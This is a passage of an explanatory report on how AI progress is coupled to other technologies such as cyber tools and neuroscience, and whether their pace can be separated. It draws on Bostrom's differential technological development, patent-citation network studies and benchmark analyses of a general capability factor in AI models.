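# Which technologies advance together with AI, and whether their pace can be separated

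## What it means for technologies to arrive together

Technologies depend on one another. A telescope needs clear glass and a telegraph needs electricity, so a delay in one field can delay another, and a breakthrough can speed up progress in related fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) is linked in this way to an unusual number of fields, including cyber tools, biology and robotics. People who work on AI policy want to know how strong each link is, and whether it is possible to practise *pacing*, which means deliberately speeding up or slowing down one technology relative to others.

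An AI model's skill at finding flaws in software can improve along with its skill at writing software, as part of a general advance. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in existing programs and building exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. Its security researchers called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), and the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also broadly outperformed Claude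 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

A *coupling* is a link between two technologies such that faster or slower progress in one changes the pace of the other. Some couplings are tight and others barely matter, so it helps to have a number:

coupling strength = percentage change in the second technology's rate of progress ÷ percentage change in the first technology's rate of progress

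Suppose that two technologies each need ten more years at today's pace, and that a government slows the first by 20%, so that it arrives after twelve and a half years. If the coupling strength is 0.25, the second slows by only 5% and arrives after about ten and a half years, two years before the first. If the coupling strength is 1, both arrive after twelve and a half years, so the government has delayed them without separating them. Coupling strength can also differ by direction. For example, better AI might speed up battery research a little, while better batteries do almost nothing for AI. Any estimate of coupling strength is only as good as the measure of progress it uses, and in most fields that measure is disputed.

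Two things are *complements* when having more of one makes the other more valuable or productive. Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are complements for an attacker, who needs both. They are also complements for a defender, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributed the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits for this reason. Complementarity concerns value rather than pace, but it often leads to coupling because people invest in whatever has just become more useful.

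Economists call a technology *general-purpose* when many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and economists look for evidence of this influence in patents. If AI is general-purpose, it will be coupled to many other technologies, but the definition does not imply that these couplings are equally strong.

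### Four ways AI can be linked to another technology

Some technologies are linked by *shared knowledge*. Two fields draw on the same findings, methods and people, so a discovery made for one is available to the other. This doesn't require an AI system to do anything, and a finding is hard to withdraw once researchers have published it.

In the Mythos case, the abilities to engineer software and to break into it arrived together because they draw on the same skills within one model: reading a program closely, keeping track of what its parts do, and trying things until something works. A developer who trains a model for engineering therefore gets the ability to break into software at the same time, without a second project.

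AI can also serve as a *research tool*. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes how better algorithms can find better chip designs, and how computer simulation of materials can speed up nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Better chips then run better algorithms, so progress in each helps the other. But someone still has to manufacture the chip or synthesise the material, and the slowest necessary step, the *bottleneck*, limits the whole process. A tenfold gain in design speed may therefore do little to speed up the finished technology.

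Finally, AI can be *one component of a product*. A self-driving car contains a model that interprets the road, along with brakes, sensors and a battery. A better model makes a better car until one of the other parts limits what the car can do. When AI is a research tool, the limit is instead on how fast people can invent the next product.

Two technologies can be linked in several of these ways at once, and a measure that weakens one link may not weaken the others. For instance, a company can train its model to refuse requests for exploits, but this doesn't affect a technique that has already been published.

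### Why moving together in time proves little

Two measures rising in the same months is weak evidence for any of these links. Epoch AI counted the software flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations recorded, and found that the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after Mythos Preview appeared. The rise may be a direct effect of a more capable model, but it may also reflect the amount of searching, which jumped in the same weeks because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search.

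One case hints that they would have. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is a single project with unusually clean code, so it can't settle the question. The evidence of a real jump is better for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. That estimate has a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and it does not show where the added skill came from.

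Two fields can also advance together because they share a common cause. Cheaper computing hardware helps nearly every branch of AI research and a good deal of neuroscience. Fields that both depend on cheaper chips will advance together even if they are not coupled, and slowing one by some other means would not affect the other. Finding a coupling requires changing one thing and holding the rest constant. For example, an old and a new model could search the same programs on the same budget, which would show whether the newer one finds more. To learn whether the skill comes from practice in coding, a laboratory could train two models that differ only in how much code they saw.

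### Bostrom's proposal

The idea of steering technologies by their relative pace goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which starts from a doubt about bans. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, especially if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies. Ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, do tolerable damage if a few producers cheat, but a single release of a self-replicating machine into the natural environment could cause an existential catastrophe.

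People can influence how fast technologies develop and the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Developments that help attack and defence equally count as neutral for security, unless a country regarded as responsible gets them first. Better code-writing may come close to helping both equally.

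Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages collected in the forum article *Differential technological development*, argues that delaying a technology is not futile even if somebody will build it anyway, because it still matters when the technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. The book grants, for the sake of argument, Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, which states that so long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

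The same passages include a simple model of why the futility argument is tempting. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B to the country that sponsors it and a larger total harm H to the world. If others are certain to build it, the harm comes regardless, and a country that refuses only loses B. So even a fairly altruistic government would build it. Bostrom's parody of this reasoning ends with the line "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" The argument holds only if refusing changes nothing. If refusing delays H by five years and a defence matures in that time, refusing could be the better choice.

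In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on the same strategy, Anders Sandberg reads the conjecture as a claim about the very long run, when accidents of history no longer affect the outcome. His examples suggest how long that can take. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, conceived in the 1820s, was not mostly complete until 1991. These examples were picked because the inventions did eventually arrive, so they are poor support for the conjecture, but they do show that a technology's arrival date can vary greatly. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and the opposite order would have spared the New World its great epidemics.

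The order in which technologies arrive is harder to choose when they are coupled, and Bostrom's own example in 2014 came from AI. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular human brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer, while neuromorphic AI borrows only some of the brain's working principles. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide, summarises the book's warning that an attempt to build whole brain emulation may produce neuromorphic AI. Bostrom gave the same warning in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, where he wrote that the effort would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before emulation achieved even a crude human-like mind. Both projects need neuroscience and computing hardware, and a team could learn enough to imitate some of the brain's working principles well before it could copy a whole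 brain.

This matters because Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the routes. He thought it would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and that it would lack the compassion a copied human might bring. A funder who backs emulation for its safety may therefore end up with neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation itself would be safer.

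Eth replied by looking for an input that the two projects do not share equally. Neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs its fine detail. Eth argued that emulation is therefore unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record activity inside the connections between living brain cells, and that faster work on such probes would favour emulation. This argument is weakened because the probes would also help neuroscience in general, as Eth acknowledged, and neuromorphic AI draws on general neuroscience. Eth had no measurements to show that the probes would help emulation more. The method is still sound, because two coupled fields may share an input that moves one much further than the other.

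### From a slogan to a framework

Bostrom's definition leaves open how one technology makes another less dangerous. Researchers then mostly at Oxford took up that question. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, pointed to clean energy, where governments hastened one group of technologies in order to limit the damage from another. The summary that they posted online, also under the title *Differential technology development*, distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology by what each does to the risky one:

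- *Safety technologies* modify it. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture on fossil-fuel power plants and the electronic locks that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- *Defensive technologies* leave it as it is and reduce the harm. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer does nothing to the quantum computer.
- *Substitute technologies* deliver similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

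A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous one, and it may come too late to be of much use. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its warheads, took years to adopt them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A defensive technology doesn't need that cooperation, and one willing sponsor is enough to start a protective project. Holding back a dangerous technology, however, requires every capable developer to abstain. Sandberg takes this as a reason to put more effort into hastening protective technologies than into delaying dangerous ones.

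The published version, Sandbrink and colleagues' *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the three kinds but changes the name. It sets two conditions: somebody must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to change its timing. It calls both "sometimes viable". The preprint had already described the approach as one lens among several and no substitute for wider governance of innovation.

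Coupling adds a further condition, which the second of these only implies. A protective technology may work well against a dangerous one and still be a poor choice to speed up, if each step towards it brings the danger forward by as much. For example, a program that finds software flaws so that their owners can repair them also gives attackers most of what they need to exploit those flaws.

### Nielsen's objection

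The framework assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen doubts that they often can, at least in advance. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts held that this apparently defensive technology would make the United States readier to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Whether the shield reduces risk depends on doctrine and on what each government believes about the other, so people can't judge it by inspecting the hardware alone.

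Nielsen finds the same problem in Bostrom's original list. In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hasten, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and that of defences against them. Nielsen replies that AI makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people now would class superintelligence as protective. The categories need work if Bostrom and the scheme's later supporters classify its central case in opposite ways.

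Experts with strong reasons to predict how research will be used have also failed. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his 1960s research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used his book in designing a stealth bomber. AI is a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg, who tells the story, concedes that the strategy is less likely to work for such technologies, whose effects are many, mixed and hard to predict.

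A narrower version of Bostrom's proposal is still usable. Nielsen accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft do. For newer technologies, Nielsen wants independent judges from varied backgrounds to re-evaluate them regularly. According to Sandberg, risks are easier to foresee when they come from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves incrementally, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more powerful than a chemical one.

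*Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay that builds on this debate, tries to avoid the sorting problem by proposing technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. A locked door would meet that requirement more easily than a program that reads code, because the code alone doesn't show whether the program's user owns the software or means to break into it.

### Three things that separation can mean

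People may mean different things by separating the pace of two technologies, and an attempt can succeed in one sense while failing in another.

Arrival may mean *invention*, the date at which something first exists anywhere. For example, Google, the US National Security Agency and others are trying to put quantum-safe encryption in place before quantum computers can break today's codes. The completion conjecture is only about separation in this sense. If it is true, such separation is always temporary.

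They may mean *ability*, what a given system can do. A developer might try to build a model that writes excellent software but cannot write an exploit. Such a gap is hard to confirm because measured ability depends on how much computing the tester uses, and a model that seems to lack a skill may show it when given more. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words or code) in simulated attacks on computer networks, the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

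Or they may mean *access*, who may use the system. Bostrom's wording changed on this point. His 2002 definition refers to retarding the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, which rules about use can achieve, but a 2019 restatement refers to retarding their "development", which is beyond the reach of such rules. Mythos Preview at its launch was a clear case of separation by access alone, because the model existed with its abilities intact but most of the world could not use it. Anthropic reported in its risk assessment that it was using the model heavily inside the company, including for coding and generating data, and that certain customers had it in a limited research preview. Meanwhile OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI judged very close in cyber ability to an early version of Mythos Preview, though well behind the version that Anthropic's partners received. A company that restricts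 access can keep a skill scarce only until another company offers something comparable.

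## How progress in one field spreads to others

To estimate coupling strengths, researchers need a long record of many technologies, and the patent archive is the fullest one. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention in return for a public description of how it works. Patent offices sort patents by technical field, and each patent cites earlier, related ones. Economists treat a citation as a sign that the newer invention drew on knowledge from the older one.

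### From citations to a network

Citations between patents add up to links between fields. If battery patents make 1,000 citations in a year and 200 of them go to chemistry patents, the link has a weight of 0.2, meaning that battery research appears to take a fifth of its knowledge from chemistry. The weight in the other direction may be far smaller, because chemists have less need of batteries.

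Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested whether a field grows faster when the fields it draws on are growing fast. They used nearly 10 million US patents in about 650 fields to build a network of citations between fields for each year from 1947 to 2017. For each field, they averaged the growth in patenting among the fields it cites, weighted by citations, and compared the result with the field's own growth. The two were clearly correlated over periods of one, five and ten years, and the correlation tended to strengthen over the decades.

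To check that the correlation was not due to chance, they rewired the network at random 1,000 times. Each field kept its set of weights, but its links pointed to randomly chosen fields. The correlation in these rewired networks was close to zero, so the pattern depends on which fields a technology draws on.

They also tried to forecast patenting from 2003 to 2017 using only data up to 2002, and compared the network model with a standard statistical model that extrapolates each field from its own history. The network model's forecast error, as a percentage of the true number of patents, was 20 points smaller on average. It was 28 points smaller when the researchers also gave the model the future growth of each field's neighbours. Without that future information, the network model did significantly worse than the standard model in 18% of fields. Some of the average gain may come from pooling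 many noisy histories, which tends to improve forecasts even when no field influences another.

### The growth equation

Pichler and colleagues explain the pattern with an equation in which a field produces new knowledge from its own research effort and from the existing knowledge in every field it cites:

new knowledge = productivity × (research effort)^α × (each field's stock of knowledge)^(β × weight), multiplied together over all fields

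In symbols:

ΔKᵢ = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × ∏ⱼ Kⱼ^(βWᵢⱼ)

Here Kᵢ is the stock of knowledge in field i, ΔKᵢ is what researchers add to it each year, θᵢ is the field's productivity, Rᵢ is its research effort, and Wᵢⱼ is the share of its citations that go to field j. If α is 0.5, then 1% more research effort yields 0.5% more new knowledge. Similarly, β is the percentage increase in new knowledge when existing knowledge in every field grows by 1%.

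If research effort in field i grows at a constant rate λᵢ, the field's knowledge eventually grows at a steady rate gᵢ:

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ

A field's growth is therefore α times the growth of its own research effort, plus β times the weighted average growth of its sources, including itself.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two fields. Both α and β are 0.5, and each field makes half its citations to itself and half to the other. Research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in the other. The average growth of the two fields is 3.5%, and half of that, 1.75 percentage points, is added to each field's growth. If the faster field is AI, its own research adds 2.5 points, so it grows by 4.25% a year. The other field's research adds 1 point, so it grows by 2.75%. Without the links, they would have grown by 5% and 2%, so the links narrow the gap between their growth rates.

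A government could now slow either field's research:

| | Growth of AI | Growth of the other field |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.25% | 2.75% |
| AI's research growth halved, from 5% to 2.5% | 2.375% | 2.125% |
| The other field's research growth frozen, from 2% to 0% | 3.75% | 1.25% |

Halving the growth of AI research lowers AI's rate of progress by 44% and the other field's by 23%, a coupling strength of about 0.5. Freezing research effort in the other field at its current level lowers that field's rate by 55% and AI's by 12%, a coupling strength of about 0.2. The two fields cite each other equally, and in both cases one field's rate falls by a third of a percentage point for every point the other's falls. The strengths differ because AI progresses faster, so the same loss in points is a smaller share of its rate.

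Pichler and colleagues chose the numbers to draw a diagram, and neither of their two fields was AI, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for AI. It does show that pacing can still work when two fields are linked. In the example, halving AI's research growth cuts its lead over the other field from 1.5 percentage points to 0.25.

In the real patent data, the estimate of β was well above 0.5, at 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. β covers all of a field's sources together, so a high value doesn't mean that every pair of fields is tightly coupled. Suppose β is 0.9 and every other field makes 5% of its citations to AI. If AI's growth falls by one percentage point, each field directly loses 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045 points. But each field also draws on the others, which have slowed too, and after many rounds the total loss is about 0.3 points. If β were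 0.5, the total loss would be only about 0.05 points. Small direct links to AI can therefore add up to a substantial coupling, but only if β really is close to 1.

### Influence or a common cause

β may be too high, because the main equation that Pichler and colleagues fitted compares a field's growth with that of its neighbours in the same years but has no term for events that lift many fields at once. Fields that cite each other often respond to the same events, such as cheaper chips or a change in patent rules, and the equation would count their shared rise as influence. The random rewiring doesn't remove this problem, because it also breaks up groups of fields that respond to the same events. The 28% gain has the same weakness, because the neighbours' future growth would reflect a shared boom even if the fields had no effect on each other.

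One remedy is to test whether earlier progress in one field predicts later progress in another. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) mapped citations among 1.8 million US patents and used the links from 1975 to 1994 to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004. They call a field *upstream* of another if the other draws on it, and they counted only upstream patents that came at least a year earlier. In their example, the rate of patenting in coatings around 1980 was similar to that in nuclear and X-ray technology. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew heavily on electrical measurement, while coatings drew on a branch of chemistry that went on to grow faster. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

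Upstream patenting explained 55% of the differences in the number of patents across fields and years. Much of that is because large fields stay large. Upstream patenting explained 14% of the changes within each field. Among several hundred narrow patent classes, when upstream patenting predicted 10% more patents in a class, the class tended to have 3% to 4% more. If patents per year are a fair measure of progress, that is a coupling strength of 0.3 to 0.4, but it describes a field's dependence on all its upstream sources together. The ten most important sources accounted for most of the effect.

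Acemoglu and colleagues report in their VoxEU summary, *Innovation network*, that upstream patenting predicted later downstream patenting but not the reverse. This is some of the best evidence for real influence, because a shared boom should have produced a correlation in both directions. However, the results disappear if the analysis leaves out all computer and communication fields. The economists may therefore have measured how computing spread through the economy in the 1990s more than a general law of invention. That would make their figures more relevant to AI, which is also a computing technology, but less useful for predicting what happens when some other field slows down.

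*Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) used the timing of patents instead of citations. It linked two fields when patents in one preceded patents in the other in the same region more often than expected by chance. The result was consistent with a growing group of fields that reinforce each other's patenting. This timing doesn't prove that one field influenced another, because a common cause may reach one field sooner.

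Citations are also flawed data. Inventors may leave out relevant patents for strategic reasons, examiners differ in which citations they add, and citation habits vary between industries. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) therefore also compares the wording of patent abstracts. It covers 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, sorted into 128 fields, and treats two fields as close if their patents share distinctive terms. This method finds similarities that citations miss, but it can't show which field influenced the other.

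In the researchers' first estimates, a 10% rise in patenting among fields with similar wording was associated with a 5.4% rise in a field's own patenting, and a 10% rise among the fields it cited was associated with a further 1.1%. These figures fell to 2.2% and 0.3% when they controlled for shocks that hit many fields to different degrees, so common causes had produced well over half of the apparent effect. In a separate test, controlling for each field's own accumulated patents and research effort reduced the figures to 1.2% and 0.1%. But when the researchers let every field respond differently, the typical response to fields with similar wording rose above 16%. Because the estimates vary so much, an average is not a reliable guide to any particular pair of technologies.

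The link also varied over time. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues looked at what happened in a field after the year its neighbours' patenting jumped most. They found no systematic response over the whole period, but after 1995 they found one that appeared within five years and then faded.

### Why users must make inventions of their own

The theory of general-purpose technologies explains why an advance may take years to affect other fields. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that such a technology mainly creates opportunities, and that its users have to make their own inventions to benefit from it. For example, a smaller and cheaper chip does not improve a hearing aid until somebody redesigns the hearing aid around it.

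The two kinds of invention are complements. Better chips make new devices more worth designing, and a larger market for devices makes chips more worth improving. But neither side collects the full benefit of its work. The chip maker can't charge for everything that device makers gain, and a device maker has no reason to consider how its orders benefit other chip users. Both therefore invest too little, and each may wait for the other to move first. Progress in a general-purpose technology can also depend on its users. If a government kept hospitals and factories from using AI, it would remove some of the reward for improving AI.

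Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, turned the idea into a model of growth in cycles. When a new general-purpose technology appears, companies first invest in the things they need to use it, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only when enough of these complementary inputs exist. Electrification is the usual historical example. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

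AI patents show long delays too. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues found in *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) that the average citation to an AI patent came from a patent granted about nine or ten years later. For AI patents from the 1990s, which have had more time to be cited, the average was 13 to 14 years. These averages include late citations to old inventions, so the first use usually comes sooner.

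How closely two fields appear to be linked depends on how long one waits before measuring. A two-year slowdown in AI might barely affect another field's progress during those two years but reduce it several years later. A government that checked for side effects at the end of the slowdown could wrongly conclude that the two fields were separate.

### Which fields draw on AI

*AI-Absorbing Innovation* (Morse and Nain, 2026), the most recent broad measurement, counts patents outside information technology that cite an AI patent. One example is a microsurgery device that picks out and magnifies the area of interest in real time, which builds on earlier patents for recognising faces. In total, the paper found 300,865 such patents between 1979 and 2024, about 4.5% of all US patents outside information technology. The share had reached about 10% by the end of that period.

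That share is rising, but it counts every patent with at least one citation to AI, while the weight in the growth equation is AI's average share of citations. If 10% of patents cite AI, that average can reach 5% only if half the citations in those patents, on average, go to AI, so the 5% used above is probably too high. The count may also include some ordinary computing, because one of the classification codes that Morse and Nain treat as AI covers digital computers in general.

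How much AI appears to feed a given field depends heavily on what counts as AI. Hötte and colleagues applied four definitions to US patents from 1990 to 2019. Together these picked out 732,000 patents, but all four agreed on only 1.37% of them. The table gives the share of AI patents that also belong to three broad areas:

| How the researchers identified AI patents | Number | Industrial operations and transport | Chemistry and metallurgy | Human needs, including medicine |
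|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords such as "neural network" and "robot" | 54,145 | 31% | 3% | 15% |
| Citations to AI research papers | 178,004 | 5% | 16% | 18% |
| World Intellectual Property Organization method | 158,652 | 11% | 1% | 8% |
| US patent office's machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 4% | 1% | 8% |

Counting patents that cite AI papers shows a strong connection with chemistry, which in this classification includes much of biotechnology. Searching for keywords shows a strong connection with manufacturing, partly because "robot" is one of the keywords. Under all four definitions, patents from a wide range of fields cite AI, and the number of patents outside AI that do so has grown, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology.

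Progress in AI spreads to many other fields, but unevenly. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports an OECD count of patents on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. From 2000 to 2023, the count was 32,780 in software, 5,994 in the life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. These are raw counts, and one would expect most of the patents to be in software. They don't show how much any of these fields would slow down if AI did.

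Evidence on pace is scarcer. *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation* (2026) covers 670 technology classes in 302 European regions from 1986 to 2021. Regions with more AI knowledge patented more across technological fields, even after accounting for how close each field was to the region's existing strengths. This fits the idea that AI helps invention in general. But regions with good universities and rich companies are likely to have both more AI knowledge and more patents, so the finding may again reflect a common cause.

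### What the patent record misses

Patents are a poor record of the AI work that matters most for policy. Companies protect much of their software through secrecy and rarely publish how they trained their best models. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* lists Samsung, Huawei and Google as the companies that applied for the most AI patents in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are among the most capable, were not in the top three. Hötte and colleagues' data also stop in 2019, before large language models came into wide use.

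Patent citations record shared knowledge and components better than they record AI's use as a research tool. A patent on a surgical device may cite the AI method inside it, because the method is a component of the product. But a chemist who uses a language model to plan an experiment has no reason to cite a patent on the model, so that link leaves no trace in citations. Citations also reveal almost nothing about exploits, because nobody patents them.

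The growth equation has a related gap because it treats research effort as an outside input, set by governments and companies. If AI systems do part of the research in another field, progress in AI directly raises research effort there, and the coupling is stronger than the citation weights imply. The coupling could be weaker if research in the other field includes a slow laboratory step that AI can't speed up, or if a boom in AI draws money and researchers away from other fields.

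Applying averages from past technologies to an unusual one is also risky. Pichler and colleagues kept the list of fields fixed, which they acknowledge ignores the emergence of breakthrough technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their subject as normal, regular innovation and leave open whether large leaps spread the same way.

Better evidence would come from something that changed the supply of AI knowledge in some places for reasons unrelated to the field under study. Morse and Nain used AI patents from nearby universities and federal laboratories this way, since a company's own fortunes are unlikely to affect the number of these patents. They studied jobs and sales, and found that companies that built on AI grew faster in both. The same design could come much closer to measuring how tightly a single field is coupled to AI if it were applied to the pace of invention in that field.

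## Why an AI model's skills tend to rise together

Patents can link one field to another, but they provide little information about the skills within a single AI model, so researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too. The skills may be tightly coupled, so that a developer could not slow one without slowing the rest. Or developers may be working hard on all of them at once, in which case they could choose to stop working on one.

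### From many scores to one number

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from 1, when they rise and fall in step, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one rises as the other falls. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models' scores. If five models rank in the same order on a mathematics test and a coding test, the rank correlation is 1. If the model that came third in mathematics comes first in coding and the other four keep their order, it is 0.7.

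Ten tests make 45 pairs, which is a lot of correlations to take in. *Principal component analysis* replaces them with a few weighted sums of the scores. The first component is the sum that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the spread in scores between models. The second captures as much as possible of what is left. If ten tests have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation, the first component is simply the average score, and its share of the variance is:

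share = (1 + 9 × correlation) ÷ 10

A correlation of 0.73 gives a share of 76%, while a correlation of 0 gives 10%. With only four tests, the share can't fall below 25%, so a high share from a few tests is less impressive than it looks.

*Factor analysis* assumes that a hidden ability affects every test and that each test also has some variation of its own. It attributes only the shared variance to the factor, which is 73% of the total in the same example. A single factor that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores is called a *general capability factor*. The general factor in human test scores is weaker. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of their variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists still disagree about whether the human factor reflects one real ability or only summarises many overlapping ones.

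### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a score for each model based on the general factor. Its *Overview* explains that the score combines results from 41 benchmarks, including old ones that are too easy for recent models and new ones that older models could not attempt. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their results show which is harder. A chain of these overlaps puts all the benchmarks and models on one scale.

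The formula comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, but it barely distinguishes between models far above it or between models far below it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and fixes the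 scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede that this is "of course not the case" but defend the assumption as the simplest thing to try. The formula works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. But its errors had a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

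Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculate each model's capability using only one subject's benchmarks (the cyber index adds some of its own). A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does mathematics as well as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Comparing the two scores is therefore a convenient way to check whether a developer has managed to hold one skill back.

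### The evidence for a general factor

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (its write-up also gives the number as 15) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Sharing a subject therefore adds little to the correlation, although some of these comparisons rest on as few as five models.

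Larger samples give a similar result. In March, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In August, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reported that the first component accounted for 79.4% across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations. Both also left out the leaderboard's one benchmark with images, which Zhu dropped because too few models had been tested on it.

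Zhu mainly tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use measure anything that the other eight do not. Zhu counted how many factors stood out from what random data of the same size would produce. Only one did, so the work benchmarks had no factor of their own. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden work scores, and three factors accounted for 81%.

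The two tests give different results because one is much harder to pass. In a sample of this size, a second factor would have had to be about 70% larger to count as structure, while even a small gain in prediction can be statistically clear. The gain appeared with the linear models that predicted best but reversed with decision trees. It also appeared, on average, for the eight other benchmarks, so it doesn't show that professional work is a separate skill. But it does mean AI models with the same overall score can differ in predictable ways, even when the standard test finds only one factor.

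### Where one number fails

More varied tests weaken the general factor. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, which then covered 39 benchmarks, and the first component captured only about half the variance. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component that barely stood out from noise but was easy to interpret. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer on its own, and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

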